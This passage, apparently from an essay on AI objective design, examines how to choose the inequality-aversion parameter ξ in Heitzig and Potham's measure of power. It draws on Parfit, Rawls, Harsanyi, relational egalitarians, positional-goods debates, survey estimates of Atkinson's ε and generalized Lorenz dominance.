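A second reason is Parfit's Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Diminishing worth makes the thousandth option count for less because it does the person less good, but on the Priority View a benefit to a well-off person counts for less even if it does them as much good as it would do someone worse off. If a bit of power benefits everyone equally, ξ measures only this priority.

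Parfit illustrates the view with people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a weak person's claim likewise depends on how little they have, not on how much others have. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate has this structure, because each person's term depends only on that person's own bits. Broome recalls that around 1991 economists already knew views of this kind well, while philosophers were only beginning to discover them.

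We can derive a value of ξ from one of Parfit's examples, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The healthy child therefore has five times as much at stake, but Nagel considers it more urgent to benefit the disabled child.

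The city ranks higher at any ξ above about 0.18 if the figures are bits, or above about 0.88 if they are option counts. The same moral judgment leads to thresholds that differ by a factor of almost five, depending on what we take an equal benefit to be. Parfit warns that his figures are less precise than they look, and says that the Priority View doesn't specify how much priority to give, so "we must simply use our judgement". The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who defends Atkinson's form as a version of this view, likewise treats the parameter as a matter for moral judgment about leaky transfers.

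A critic can accept all this and still ask why power should be what matters. Adler applies his formula to lifetime wellbeing, and power is at best a rough sign of wellbeing. A person can have many options while in constant pain, or be content with few.

If a designer cares about power only as a sign of wellbeing, ξ should be lower than the parameter they would use for wellbeing itself. Nobody knows how much wellbeing each additional bit of power adds, but suppose it adds half a unit on average, with random differences between people that don't depend on their power. A designer who would use a parameter of 2 for wellbeing should then set ξ to 2 × 0.5 = 1. If each bit added only a tenth of a unit, ξ should be 0.2.

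A defender of ξ can reply that the ability to choose matters in itself. Parfit (1997) explicitly allows benefits to include people's range of opportunities. Heitzig and Potham's measure also has a practical advantage. It scores each goal between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the aggregate by wanting things with unlimited intensity, which philosophers call the "utility monster" problem. But this scoring also means that someone's most desperate wish counts no more than a whim. I see no way to avoid this within a measure that ignores what people actually want, so priority for power needs the premise that having choices is valuable whatever one chooses.

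Parfit also distinguishes between people who are worse off now and people who are worse off in their lives as a whole. Suppose two people take turns, so that each has 5 bits one day and 1 bit the next. Under another arrangement, one person always has 5 bits and the other always has 1. Taking turns looks fairer over a lifetime. But Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at each moment before they combine the moments, and on every day one person has 5 bits and the other has 1, so both arrangements get the same score whatever the value of ξ.

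### Choosing without knowing who one will be

A third argument is based on which distribution a person would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whose position they would occupy. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi assumed that this person has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility. The best distribution is then the one with the highest average utility, and inequality aversion amounts to risk aversion.

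This gives ξ a second meaning. A distribution of power becomes a lottery over positions, and the equally distributed equivalent becomes the number of options that the chooser would accept for certain instead of the lottery. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you have no choice at all or unlimited options. With Heitzig and Potham's formula, the toss is exactly as good as having 2^(1/ξ) options for certain:

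| ξ | Certain options that are as good as the toss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.26 |

A person who would rather take the toss than two certain options, but would rather have eight certain options than take the toss, has a ξ between 1/3 and 1. (An AI system would treat the risk of ending up in a weak position and the risk of a bad event alike only if Heitzig and Potham's parameters for time and uncertainty, η and ρ, multiply to 1.)

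In Harsanyi's version, the veil gives us a way to measure what options are worth, but it adds no reason to favor the weak. If utility is proportional to bits, the chooser ranks distributions by the sum of bits, which again means ξ is close to 0. Any greater aversion has to come from the chooser's own reluctance to gamble with bits.

The philosopher John Rawls began from a similar starting point, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) the people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities to positions, so they choose the society whose worst position is best. This rule, called maximin, corresponds to an infinite ξ. Harsanyi objected that someone who followed maximin in daily life could never cross a road, because crossing always carries some chance of a fatal accident.

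Rawls could reply that he recommended maximin for choosing a society's basic institutions, not for daily life. In that choice, probabilities are unreliable, the guaranteed minimum is satisfactory and the alternatives could be intolerable. This reply defends his theory, but it also means that his argument doesn't support using maximin in an assistant that books meeting rooms. A designer who can estimate probabilities is closer to Harsanyi's situation, where ξ can be any value that matches a reasonable attitude to risk.

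A deeper objection to both versions is that in a gamble, the same person faces both the possible gain and the possible loss. But when the assistant books the rooms ahead, the colleague who is left with two options gets nothing out of the manager's 32. Defenders of the veil answer that an equal chance of either position would have been fair to both. However, the colleague never had that chance, so it does little to compensate for the loss. Someone who finds the objection convincing has a reason to be more averse to inequality than to risk, so for them the veil gives a lower limit for ξ rather than its value.

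### Domination and equal standing

The arguments so far have been about how much power each person has, but another tradition looks at how people stand to one another. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone is unfree if another person could interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Elizabeth Anderson holds that the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals. Hausman (2014) writes that egalitarians of this kind care about respect and avoiding domination, and only indirectly about how much each person has.

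Niko Kolodny objects to being someone's inferior in a social hierarchy. According to Wilson's (2024) review of his book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny thinks a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or the regard people receive. He considers these inequalities less objectionable if they are brief, limited to certain matters or easy to escape, or if the same people also meet as equals in some other relationship.

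*What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2024), another review, asks whether Kolodny adequately explains what is wrong with hierarchy. Kolodny tries to show that we already rely on the objection to hierarchy. Even an ideal state, which met everyone's needs and used force only in justified defense, would have to answer the complaint that some people in it are above others. This is a good reason to take the objection seriously, but it doesn't tell us how much power it is worth giving up for a more equal relationship.

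These arguments don't directly support a value of ξ. Two people can stand as equals with 2 bits of power each or with 20, and lowering the stronger person's power can sometimes end a hierarchy as well as raising the weaker person's. But ξ only determines how much gains at different levels of power count.

### Two bits each, or two and twenty

The difference becomes a problem when the strongest person gains and nobody else loses. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, and an AI system can raise one of them to 20 bits while the other stays at 2. One person would have four options and the other about a million. Because of Heitzig and Potham's monotonicity axiom, P2, this counts as an improvement at every ξ. A higher value only makes the improvement smaller:

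| ξ | Equal level that would be as good as 2 and 20 bits |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 11 bits each |
| 0.1 | 8.4 bits each |
| 1 | 3 bits each |
| 3 | 2.3 bits each |
| 10 | 2.1 bits each |

No member of the family ranks 2 and 20 below 2 and 2. Even the minimum treats the two distributions as equally good. This may surprise someone who worries about concentrated power, since the score is supposed to be averse to inequality.

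The natural reply is that the example leaves out the harm a person with a million options can do by outbidding, threatening or overruling a person with four. But any such harm already appears as lost power for the weaker person. If the model includes the stronger person's interference, the weaker person has less than 2 bits.

When two people start out equal, a large enough gain for one outweighs any loss to the other of less than 1/ξ bits. The reply therefore works only if the measured harm is at least 1/ξ bits.

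To test the measure against Pettit's kind master, suppose the stronger person can now block everything the weaker one might want to do, but would do so only in pursuit of some goals. Heitzig and Potham average other people's behavior over all the goals they might have, without assuming that the master's actual goals are kind, so the master's personal kindness doesn't affect the measure. This brings the measure closer to Pettit's concern than one might expect, given that it is based on predicted behavior.

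If the stronger person would block the weaker one in pursuit of a fraction q of their possible goals, each of the weaker person's four options has a probability of 1 − q. At ζ = 2, this lowers their power by −2 log₂(1 − q) bits. Setting the loss equal to 1/ξ gives the value of q above which the master's rise makes things worse:

| ξ | Loss needed | Share of the master's possible goals that must lead to blocking |
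|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 50% |
| 1 | 1 bit | 29% |
| 3 | 0.33 bits | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 3% |

A higher ξ thus makes the system more sensitive to domination, which is an argument for it. But if habit or custom almost always keeps masters from interfering, q is close to 0 and the rise still counts as an improvement. For Pettit, someone who depends on a master's habits is still unfree.

A designer could respond by computing each person's power as if everyone else would do their worst. In the example, the weaker person would then have no secure choice, and at ξ = 1 the master's rise would clearly make things worse. However, almost anybody could attack a passer-by, and a group of neighbors could block nearly anything one of them tried to do. A worst-case measure would therefore put most people near zero and give a slave and a free citizen nearly the same score. Kolodny makes a similar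 point against Pettit's view, arguing that other people always have some capacity to interfere, at least when they act together, so a complaint about that capacity may be impossible to satisfy. Wilson considers this a serious challenge.

Other cases involve no interference. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) describes a society where drivers sometimes give lifts to hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never to Black ones. Refusing somebody a lift doesn't interfere with their choice. Kolodny therefore distinguishes between having power over a person and having greater power than that person, and objects to both.

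If nobody gave lifts before, Black hitchhikers have lost no counted options and White hitchhikers have gained some, so the aggregate rises at every ξ. Kolodny also imagines a law that announces harsher punishments for assaults on White people than for assaults on Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Everyone's power stays the same, so the aggregate doesn't change, but Black people have an inferior status.

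The reply is right about harms that reduce what people can do, provided the model of their behavior is good, but it fails for unequal status that leaves everyone's options intact. Even where harm reduces options, there is little evidence for the reply, because Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet investigated people's ability to influence one another's power.

### Goods whose value depends on rank

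For some goods, the step from 2 and 2 to 2 and 20 is impossible. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2006) call a good positional if its absolute value to a person depends on that person's place in its distribution. Education is one of their main examples, since a degree's value in the job market depends on how many competitors have a better one. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, calls political power the stock example. Doubling everyone's votes gives nobody more influence, and one person can gain influence only if someone else loses it.

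With a good like this, the weaker person has fewer options when the stronger person has more, so the reply holds. Brighouse and Swift go further and argue that taking a positional good away from those who have most of it benefits the others in some respect, even if nobody receives what was taken. If so, people who care only about absolute levels, as the Priority View requires, would sometimes have to support leveling down.

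Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, rejects this claim with an example in which ten people compete for three attractive jobs. The jobs go to the three people with the most education. If the differences in education narrow but the ranking stays the same, the same three people still get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers need some other way to choose, and there are still only three jobs.

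Suppose each of the top three can have either an attractive job or an ordinary one, which gives them two options, or 1 bit, and the other seven can have only an ordinary one, which is 0 bits. If equal education leads to a lottery, everyone has an ordinary job available and a 30% chance of an attractive one. At ζ = 2, this is 1 + 0.3² = 1.09 options, or 0.12 bits. Seven people each gain 0.12 bits and three each lose 0.88. The lottery has a higher aggregate score only if ξ is above about 3.8.

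Tyssedal considers a mere chance of doing better under a new procedure too insubstantial to count as a benefit. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes it but discounts it steeply. Freiman adds that leveling down can reduce the supply of what people compete for. If leveling down opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents the creation of six others they could have had, it harms them by the standard meant to justify it.

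Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, accepts that economic growth, or a change in how employers use education, may help the worse off more than leveling would, but argues that this isn't true of goods that consist in having a certain rank. Nobody can increase the number of people who come first in a race without changing what coming first means. Civic status, a person's rank as a citizen, is also such a good. It requires an equal distribution of rights and resources, and people must also know that everyone has an equal share and that they have it because they are equals.

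A designer could try to include status by adding goals such as "being nobody's inferior" to each person's list. If the stronger person's rise to 20 bits in our example makes the weaker person lose one of four goals, the weaker person drops from 2 bits to 1.58. By the rule of 1/ξ bits, the rise then makes things worse at any ξ above about 2.4.

The result depends entirely on how many such goals are on the list. If the weaker person has a hundred goals and loses one, ξ would have to be about 69. The list would also contain opposite goals, such as being above everyone else. Freiman gives the example of the soprano Maria Callas, who demanded one dollar more than the next-best-paid singer at any opera house where she performed. If that counts as a possible goal, ending a hierarchy takes an option away from the person at the top.

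### Penalizing the gap itself

If no ξ can express an objection to gaps, one could subtract the gap from the score. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula of this type to describe how people feel about their own payoffs. A person's utility is their payoff, minus a penalty for having less than others and a penalty, no larger than the first, for having more. If we apply the formula to two people's bits and add up the results, we get:

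- score: total bits − g × difference in bits

Here g is the sum of the two penalties.

| g | 2 and 2 bits | 2 and 20 bits | 1 and 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | −5 | 2 |

At g = 0 the score is the sum of bits. At g = 1 it is twice the minimum, because subtracting the difference cancels the stronger person's extra bits. Between these values, the gap counts against a distribution, but a gain for the stronger person still raises the score. With 2 and 20 bits, the stronger person's extra power lowers the score only if g is above 1, which makes the score more averse to inequality than the minimum is.

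If there are more than two people and we average each person's penalties over the others, the strongest person's weight is 1 − g. For g between 0 and 1, the result is a sum weighted by rank, like the Gini-type scores that violate independence. When g is above 1, the strongest person's weight is negative.

At g = 1.5, the score ranks 1 bit each above 2 and 20 bits, although both people have less. It even ranks neither person having any choice, which scores 0, above 2 and 20 bits. An AI system with this objective would have a reason to destroy people's options even when this helps nobody.

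Parfit calls this problem the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one way good, even when a disaster removes it by making the better-off as badly off as everyone else. On this view, it would be in one way better if all sighted people went blind, though this would give no one sight. Parfit notes that egalitarians can still call leveling down wrong, since they also value things other than equality. But an AI system's score has to compare outcomes overall, so if it ranks 2 and 2 above 2 and 20, it counts the loss of the extra 18 bits as an overall improvement.

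A separate question is whether a gap between 2 and 20 bits is wrong when nobody suffers from it. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other, one at 100 and the other at 200. There is no envy, dependence or status between the halves, so someone who prefers everyone to be at 145 must either think the inequality bad in itself or give priority to the half at 100. Relational egalitarians don't object to this inequality, because the two halves have no relationship. A penalty on every gap would therefore be too broad for them, even without the problem of leveling down.

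Parfit notes that people who think it wrong to create inequality, but don't object to inequality itself, need not think that its disappearance is always an improvement. A designer could apply this view by forbidding the AI system to give one person far more power than the people who depend on that person, without rewarding it for reducing anyone's power. A score that depends only on the distribution can't do this, because it would have to rank 2 and 2 above 2 and 20 when the system creates the gap, but not when it removes it. The rule would have to apply to the system's actions, alongside whatever ξ the designer chooses.

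An AI system that follows a rule against creating hierarchies could still leave existing ones alone. Parfit describes a similar case, in which we are about to share something equally and a gust of wind scatters it unequally. Someone who objects only to unfair sharing may see no reason to correct the result. A designer who wanted the system to reduce existing hierarchies would still have to say how much power anyone may lose for that purpose.

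## Can the value be read off people's choices or public policy?

Economists have asked the public how much more a poor person's gain should count than a rich person's, and some governments have written an answer into their guidance. These answers are values of Atkinson's ε. A designer could convert one to ξ, since ε = 1 + ξ for option counts, but nearly all of them concern income or health, and they vary widely even within those areas.

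### From an accepted loss to ε

In the classic question, the government takes money from a rich person to help a poor one, part of it is lost on the way, and the respondent decides how large a loss is acceptable. The economist Arthur Okun introduced the idea in 1975, comparing the transfer to carrying money in a leaky bucket.

In Atkinson's form, if one person has r times the income of another, an extra euro counts r^ε times as much for the poorer one. The transfer breaks even when one euro in r^ε arrives:

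- share that must arrive: s = 1/r^ε
- parameter: ε = log(1/s) / log r

Suppose two people have 3,200 and 800 euros a month, so that r is 4. Someone who would take 100 euros from the first as long as at least 25 reach the second accepts a loss of up to 75 percent, and their ε is log(100/25) / log 4 = 1. Their ε would be 0.5 if they required at least 50 euros to arrive, and 2 if they required only 6.25.

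The accepted loss means little without the income gap. According to *Interpreting inequality measures and changes in inequality*, a New Zealand Treasury working paper, a judge with an ε of 0.2 accepts a loss of 13 percent when one person is twice as rich as the other. The same judge accepts 53.5 percent in an imaginary group of six where one person has 90 percent of the income. (The paper also gives 35 percent as the acceptable loss for an ε of 1.5 and a twofold gap. That is the share that arrives, and the loss is about 65 percent.)

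### Two questions, two answers

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, asked groups of students in Australia and Israel about leaky transfers, in which some of the money taken from a richer person is lost before it reaches a poorer one. The median inequality aversion was between 0.1 and 0.2, far below the values economists usually assume. At that level, if the richer person had four times the poorer person's income, the typical student would accept losing at most 24 percent of the transfer. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objected that the study was meant to measure aversion to inequality, but its design forced the students to act as if they liked it.

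A Finnish survey suggests that the type of question matters even more than the details of its design. For *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) wrote to a random sample of 3,000 adults, and 45 percent replied. One question was about taxing people with more than 3,300 euros a month to help people with less than 800. Each respondent was shown one of four amounts that would be lost in the transfer, corresponding to an ε of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3.

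A second question offered two wage distributions, one resembling actual Finnish wages and the other with a higher average but larger differences between wages. Pirttilä and Uusitalo chose the differences so that somebody with the given ε would find the two distributions equally good. The table leaves out respondents who couldn't say.

| ε | Loss in the transfer | For the transfer | Against it | For the more equal wages | For the less equal wages |
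|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 29.6% | 36.3% | 71.7% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 75% | 28.6% | 36.5% | 66.0% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 94% | 23.1% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 23.5% | 44.1% | 58.2% | 18.7% |

The median ε is below 0.5 by the first question and above 3 by the second. The limit of 3 should probably be 4. The formula behind the second question assumes that the average wage is 10 percent higher in the less equal distribution. But in the wages respondents saw in the last row, the median is 10 percent higher and the average about 14 percent higher, so someone would need an ε of 4 to be indifferent.

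The answers to the first question hardly depend on the loss. Almost a quarter of respondents favored the transfer when 1.50 euros out of 100 would arrive, compared with 30 percent when 50 would. Most people seem to have judged the tax itself rather than how much money would be lost. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that some want fair wages but oppose unconditional transfers to people who don't work. Of the 505 respondents who rejected the transfer, 63 percent preferred the more equal wages.

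Still, both measures predicted people's views on taxes and unemployment benefits, so the answers weren't just noise. Other research also finds a gap between the two methods. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* notes that leaky transfers give values close to zero, while choices between whole income distributions give much larger ones.

The larger values may partly reflect risk aversion. If I choose a society without knowing my place in it, I may prefer an equal one simply to avoid ending up poor. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, tried to separate this motive from inequality aversion by having Swedish students choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. The median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Most students were also willing to give up some income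 to live in a more equal society, which risk aversion alone doesn't explain.

The range from 2 to 3 therefore estimates ε only for those who think choosing from behind a veil of ignorance shows what is fair. Most people's judgments don't follow that rule. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of questionnaires and experiments, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report that people choose differently behind the veil than when they divide things among others as a planner, which is the position of a designer who sets ξ.

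### Why the values for health are so large

Surveys on health give much higher values of ε. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) told respondents that people in the richest fifth of the country can expect about 74 years in full health, and people in the poorest fifth about 62. Respondents then chose between Program A, which would add seven years for the rich and three for the poor, and Program B, which would add three for the rich and initially eight for the poor. Program B's benefit to the poor shrank over seven choices.

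The median answer among 244 people gave an ε of 10.95. At that value, program B is as good as program A if it gives the poor about half a year more and the rich four years less.

The parameter has to be large for health because the ratio between 74 and 62 is so small, so its size doesn't mean that people care many times more about inequality in health than in income. An ε of 10.95 makes a small gain for the poorest fifth count about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth, because (74/62)^10.95 is about 7. If the rich had four times as much as the poor, as in the Finnish survey, an ε of only 1.4 would produce the same weight. Some studies that directly compare health and income find more aversion to inequality in income.

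For power, the same weight could correspond to almost any ξ. Suppose we think an extra option should count seven times as much for a person with 2 options as for a person with 16. This gives an ε of 0.94, so ξ would be slightly negative. If the stronger person had 4 options instead of 16, the same weight would require a ξ of 1.8.

Even for health in a single country, estimates of inequality aversion vary widely. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review, covers 15 studies, of which eight found aversion to inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. One of the 15 gives an ε between 5.8 and 7.6, and another gives 28.9, which makes a gain for the poorest fifth count 166 times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

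These differences can change policy. Robson and colleagues discuss two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminding everybody adds more years of healthy life in total. Targeting the most deprived areas reduces inequality, but it ranks higher only if ε is above 8. Their own estimate is above 8 and so supports targeting, while the estimate of 5.8 to 7.6 supports reminding everyone.

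In *Aversion to Health Inequality*, Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023) had a representative UK sample of 337 people allocate resources that determined other people's health. They varied what participants knew about those people's incomes, to separate aversion to health inequality itself from aversion to health inequality caused by income. The median participant was strongly averse to health inequality itself.

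### Answers that fit no value

A median can also hide that many people's judgments don't fit the formula. In the English survey, 27 percent of respondents valued equality so much that they would accept a smaller gain for the poor to get it. No value of ε leads to that choice, because Atkinson's formula counts any gain as an improvement when nobody loses. Another 16 percent preferred to benefit the rich, which requires a negative ε.

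Among the 440 respondents in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, 41 percent were strict egalitarians and 33 percent favored the rich. The median ε was 9.1, but only 21 percent belonged to the middle group this value describes. In two Spanish studies, the median respondent was a strict egalitarian, so there was no median ε to report.

For income, rank-based formulas often fit people's answers better than Atkinson's does. Amiel and colleagues found that a formula based on the Gini index did so. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) reports a web experiment in which rank-based formulas matched the median respondent almost perfectly, but those that satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle fit individuals poorly. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that a large share of participants in earlier studies reject that principle.

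A survey can't settle ξ for a designer who has doubts about Heitzig and Potham's axioms, because a value of ξ only has a meaning if the formula is right. Many people violate the axioms, which could mean that the axioms are wrong. The violations could also be mistakes, since many people get percentages wrong and a questionnaire gives them little time to notice.

*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) directly tested what people think an impartial helper should do, in order to learn what they expect of leaders and assistive AI systems. Participants played a manager who chooses one drink for two guests, knowing how much each guest would enjoy each drink. The researchers compared four rules for choosing the drink: the highest total enjoyment, the best result for the worse-off guest, the smallest difference in enjoyment between the guests, and the highest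 enjoyment for either guest.

Maximin described the choices best, though participants moved somewhat towards the highest total when told that they were one of the guests. Maximin's better fit seems to support an infinite ξ, but many finite values lead to the same choices. In one example, the best drink for the worse-off guest gives the two guests (5, 8) units of enjoyment, and the drink with the highest total gives them (4, 11). Under Atkinson's form, (5, 8) ranks higher at every ε above about 1.5. Distinguishing an ε of 2 from maximin would take cases with a much larger sacrifice, such as a choice between (5, 8) and (4, 100), where an ε of 2 favors the second drink and maximin favors the first.

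### Values in official use

Governments need a single number even though surveys disagree. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to assessing public spending, used an exponent of 1.3. With that exponent, a pound for a household with half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound for a household at the median. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer, and it adds no separate moral priority for the poor.

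The United Nations' Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index lowers a country's score when its people have unequal lifespans, schooling or incomes. It sets ε to 1 for all three, so it uses the geometric mean. One person without schooling would make that mean zero, so the index first adds a year to everyone's schooling. A measure of power could similarly add a small amount to everyone's power.

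Official values also attract criticism. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an ε of 1, which the economist Partha Dasgupta criticized as unacceptably low. A higher value gives more weight to poor people today relative to richer future generations, and so supports slower cuts in emissions.

Some economists infer ε from a country's existing taxes by finding the value that would make those taxes the best possible ones. This treats the tax schedule as the government's moral judgment, although the schedule also reflects who had enough influence to shape it. If powerful people have kept their taxes low, the resulting ε will be low, implying that society doesn't mind inequality much. This makes the method a poor way to choose a parameter meant to protect people with little power.

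### From income to options

To turn an ε for income into a ξ, we have to know how options depend on income. Suppose people care about income only because of the options it buys, and that a person's options X are proportional to y^k, where y is their income and k is fixed. If k = 1, doubling a person's income doubles their options, while if k = 0.5, they need four times the income to have twice the options.

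Heitzig and Potham's score adds up X^(−ξ), which is then proportional to y^(−kξ). Atkinson's form on income adds up y^(1−ε). The two rank income distributions alike if the exponents are equal:

- ξ = (ε for income − 1) / k

At k = 1, the Green Book's exponent of 1.3 corresponds to ξ = 0.3, and the range of 2 to 3 in Carlsson and colleagues corresponds to ξ from 1 to 2. The UN's value of 1 corresponds to ξ = 0 at every k, and Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out ξ = 0.

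However, Heitzig and Potham find another relation plausible, in which bits grow in proportion to money. A euro then buys the same fraction of a bit for rich and poor, so it counts 2^(ξ × gap in bits) times as much for the poorer person. An accepted loss then gives:

- ξ = log₂(1/s) / gap in bits

The table applies both conversions to two people with 3,200 and 800 euros a month. They are 3 bits apart at one bit per 800 euros and 24 bits apart at one bit per 100 euros.

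| How income turns into power | ξ if a 50% loss is acceptable | ξ if a 75% loss is acceptable | ξ if a 94% loss is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options grow with the square root of income | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Options grow in proportion to income | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| One bit for every 800 euros | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| One bit for every 100 euros | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

In the first two rows, a person who accepts a loss of 50 percent isn't averse to inequality in bits. This holds for any k, because ξ is negative whenever ε for income is below 1. Both leaky-transfer studies found medians below 0.5, so under this assumption they are evidence against the Pigou–Dalton principle in bits. In the last two rows, anyone who accepts any loss has a positive ξ.

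Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth, and the answer probably differs between countries. Income may add fewer options in a place with free schools and libraries than in one where everything has a price. The starting assumption is also doubtful. People who support transfers to the poor may be thinking of hunger or cold, and their answers would then be weak evidence of how they want power to be shared.

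### Asking about decisions

Asking about power itself would be more direct. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of participants valued holding a decision right beyond the benefit they could expect from using it. This supports treating power as valuable in itself. But the participants weighed their own decision rights against money. Estimating ξ requires somebody to compare the power of two other people, and none of the studies discussed here includes that comparison.

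A survey could make it with a leaky transfer of decisions. Suppose one person makes five independent yes-or-no decisions about a shared building and another makes one, so they have 5 bits and 1 bit. The second person can be given one more decision, but a reorganization is necessary, and the first person loses more decisions than the second gains. (The landlord takes over the rest, and we leave the landlord's power aside.) The largest acceptable loss sets a range for ξ:

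| Decisions the first person loses | Resulting bits | Acceptable if ξ is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 2 | above 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | above 0.41 |
| 3 | 2 and 2 | above 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | never |

A respondent who would accept the loss of two decisions but not three has a ξ between 0.41 and 0.88. Someone who rejects even the first row rejects the Pigou–Dalton principle in bits, and someone who accepts the last row has a preference that no ξ can express. The same question could identify higher values of ξ if it used more decisions and larger gaps.

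Schokkaert and Tarroux stress that people's views on income differences depend heavily on whether they attribute the differences to effort or luck. Respondents to such a survey about decisions would probably also want to know who is competent, who has to live with the results and how the first person came to make five of the six decisions. Heitzig and Potham's score does not account for any of these factors, so the survey would have to rule them out, for example by stating that both people are equally competent and equally affected.

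Respondents' beliefs about the present situation can also distort their answers. In a study that Schokkaert and Tarroux describe, East Germans seemed to want more redistribution of wages than West Germans. But when asked which wages would be fair, the two groups wanted the same degree of inequality. East Germans believed that actual wages were more unequal. Since people know even less about how many options others have, a survey about power would have to tell respondents the distribution.

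### Who should set the value?

Heitzig and Potham call ξ a normative parameter, so choosing it is a moral rather than technical decision. By default, the developers of an AI system would make this decision. They know best what the parameter does, but they are among the people who would lose influence under a high ξ. Schokkaert and Tarroux raise a similar worry about economists and philosophers, whose intuitions may be biased if they are mostly well-paid, highly educated white men.

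They also point out that majority support doesn't make a principle of justice right, but they see two reasons to pay attention to public opinion. In a democracy, a policy that most people reject is almost impossible to carry out, and other people's considered judgments are evidence that a moral theory should try to account for. These are reasons to consult the public about ξ, but they don't require adopting the median answer.

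If the public does decide, a survey gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the questions. In Finland, that person could have moved the median ε from below 0.5 to above 3 by asking about wages instead of taxes. Deliberation might help, because people would see several versions of the question and could notice when their answers conflict. Robson and colleagues showed their respondents an animated video designed to make them think carefully, and suggest this may be one reason their estimate is so much lower than the earlier value of 28.9. But the people who prepare such material also influence the result.

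A vote has a further advantage, because the power to set ξ is a form of power that Heitzig and Potham's measure can include. Suppose a developer alone chooses between a low and a high ξ. The developer can get either value with certainty, which adds 2 to their option count at ζ = 2. Each other person has a 50 percent chance of getting the value they want, which adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to theirs.

Suppose a million people vote on it instead. If every other voter is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote is decisive with probability about 0.0008, so each voter gains about 0.0008 options and all the voters together gain roughly 800. The developer loses about 1.5. If everyone has a similar number of other options, the vote gives a higher aggregate at every ξ above 0, so people who disagree about ξ could still agree to vote on it.

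The calculation assumes that everyone affected can vote. If only paying users could vote, the people with the least power would probably have the least say in how much their power counts. Few voters would know what a ξ of 0.5 means, so a fair vote would also have to offer choices they can understand, such as how many decisions one person may lose so that another gains one.

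## When does the value change which action the AI system prefers?

People who disagree about ξ may still prefer the same action. If one action leaves two people with 5 and 3 bits of power and another leaves them with 6 and 1, the first ranks higher at every ξ above 0, so the disagreement doesn't need to be resolved. In other cases, changing ξ from 0.8 to 0.9 reverses the ranking.

### Comparisons that don't depend on ξ

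We can get from 6 and 1 bits to 5 and 3 in two steps. First, one bit passes from the stronger person to the weaker, which leaves 5 and 2. Then the weaker person gains another bit. The first step is an equalizing transfer, and the second step gives one person more without taking anything from the other, so both are improvements at every ξ above 0.

A test called generalized Lorenz dominance, which the economist Anthony Shorrocks proposed for incomes in 1983, can show that one action ranks higher than another at every ξ above 0. To apply it to power, we line people up from weakest to strongest under each action and add up the bits of power held by the weakest person, then by the weakest two, and so on up to everyone. An action passes the test if its total is at least as large as the other action's at every stage and larger at some stage.

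| | 5 and 3 bits | 6 and 1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest person | 3 | 1 |
| Both together | 8 | 7 |

With two people, the test only compares the minimum and the total. If one action has the higher minimum and the other has the higher total, the choice depends on ξ. The AI system prefers the action with the higher total when ξ is close to 0 and the action with the higher minimum when ξ is large, and the preference switches at exactly one value in between.

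With three or more people, an action can fail the test and still rank higher at every ξ. A distribution of 2, 2 and 8 bits ranks above one of 1, 4 and 6 at every ξ above 0. In the first distribution, the weakest person has more (2 against 1) and the total is larger (12 against 11), but it fails the test because the weakest two people have less combined (4 against 5). The test is stricter because it also covers inequality-averse scores outside Heitzig and Potham's family. A score that counted only the first four bits of each person's power, for instance, would rank the second distribution higher, by 9 to 8.

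The test only needs to include people the decision affects, because adding the same person to both distributions never changes the result. For example, an assistant that schedules meetings for a team only has to include the team's members.

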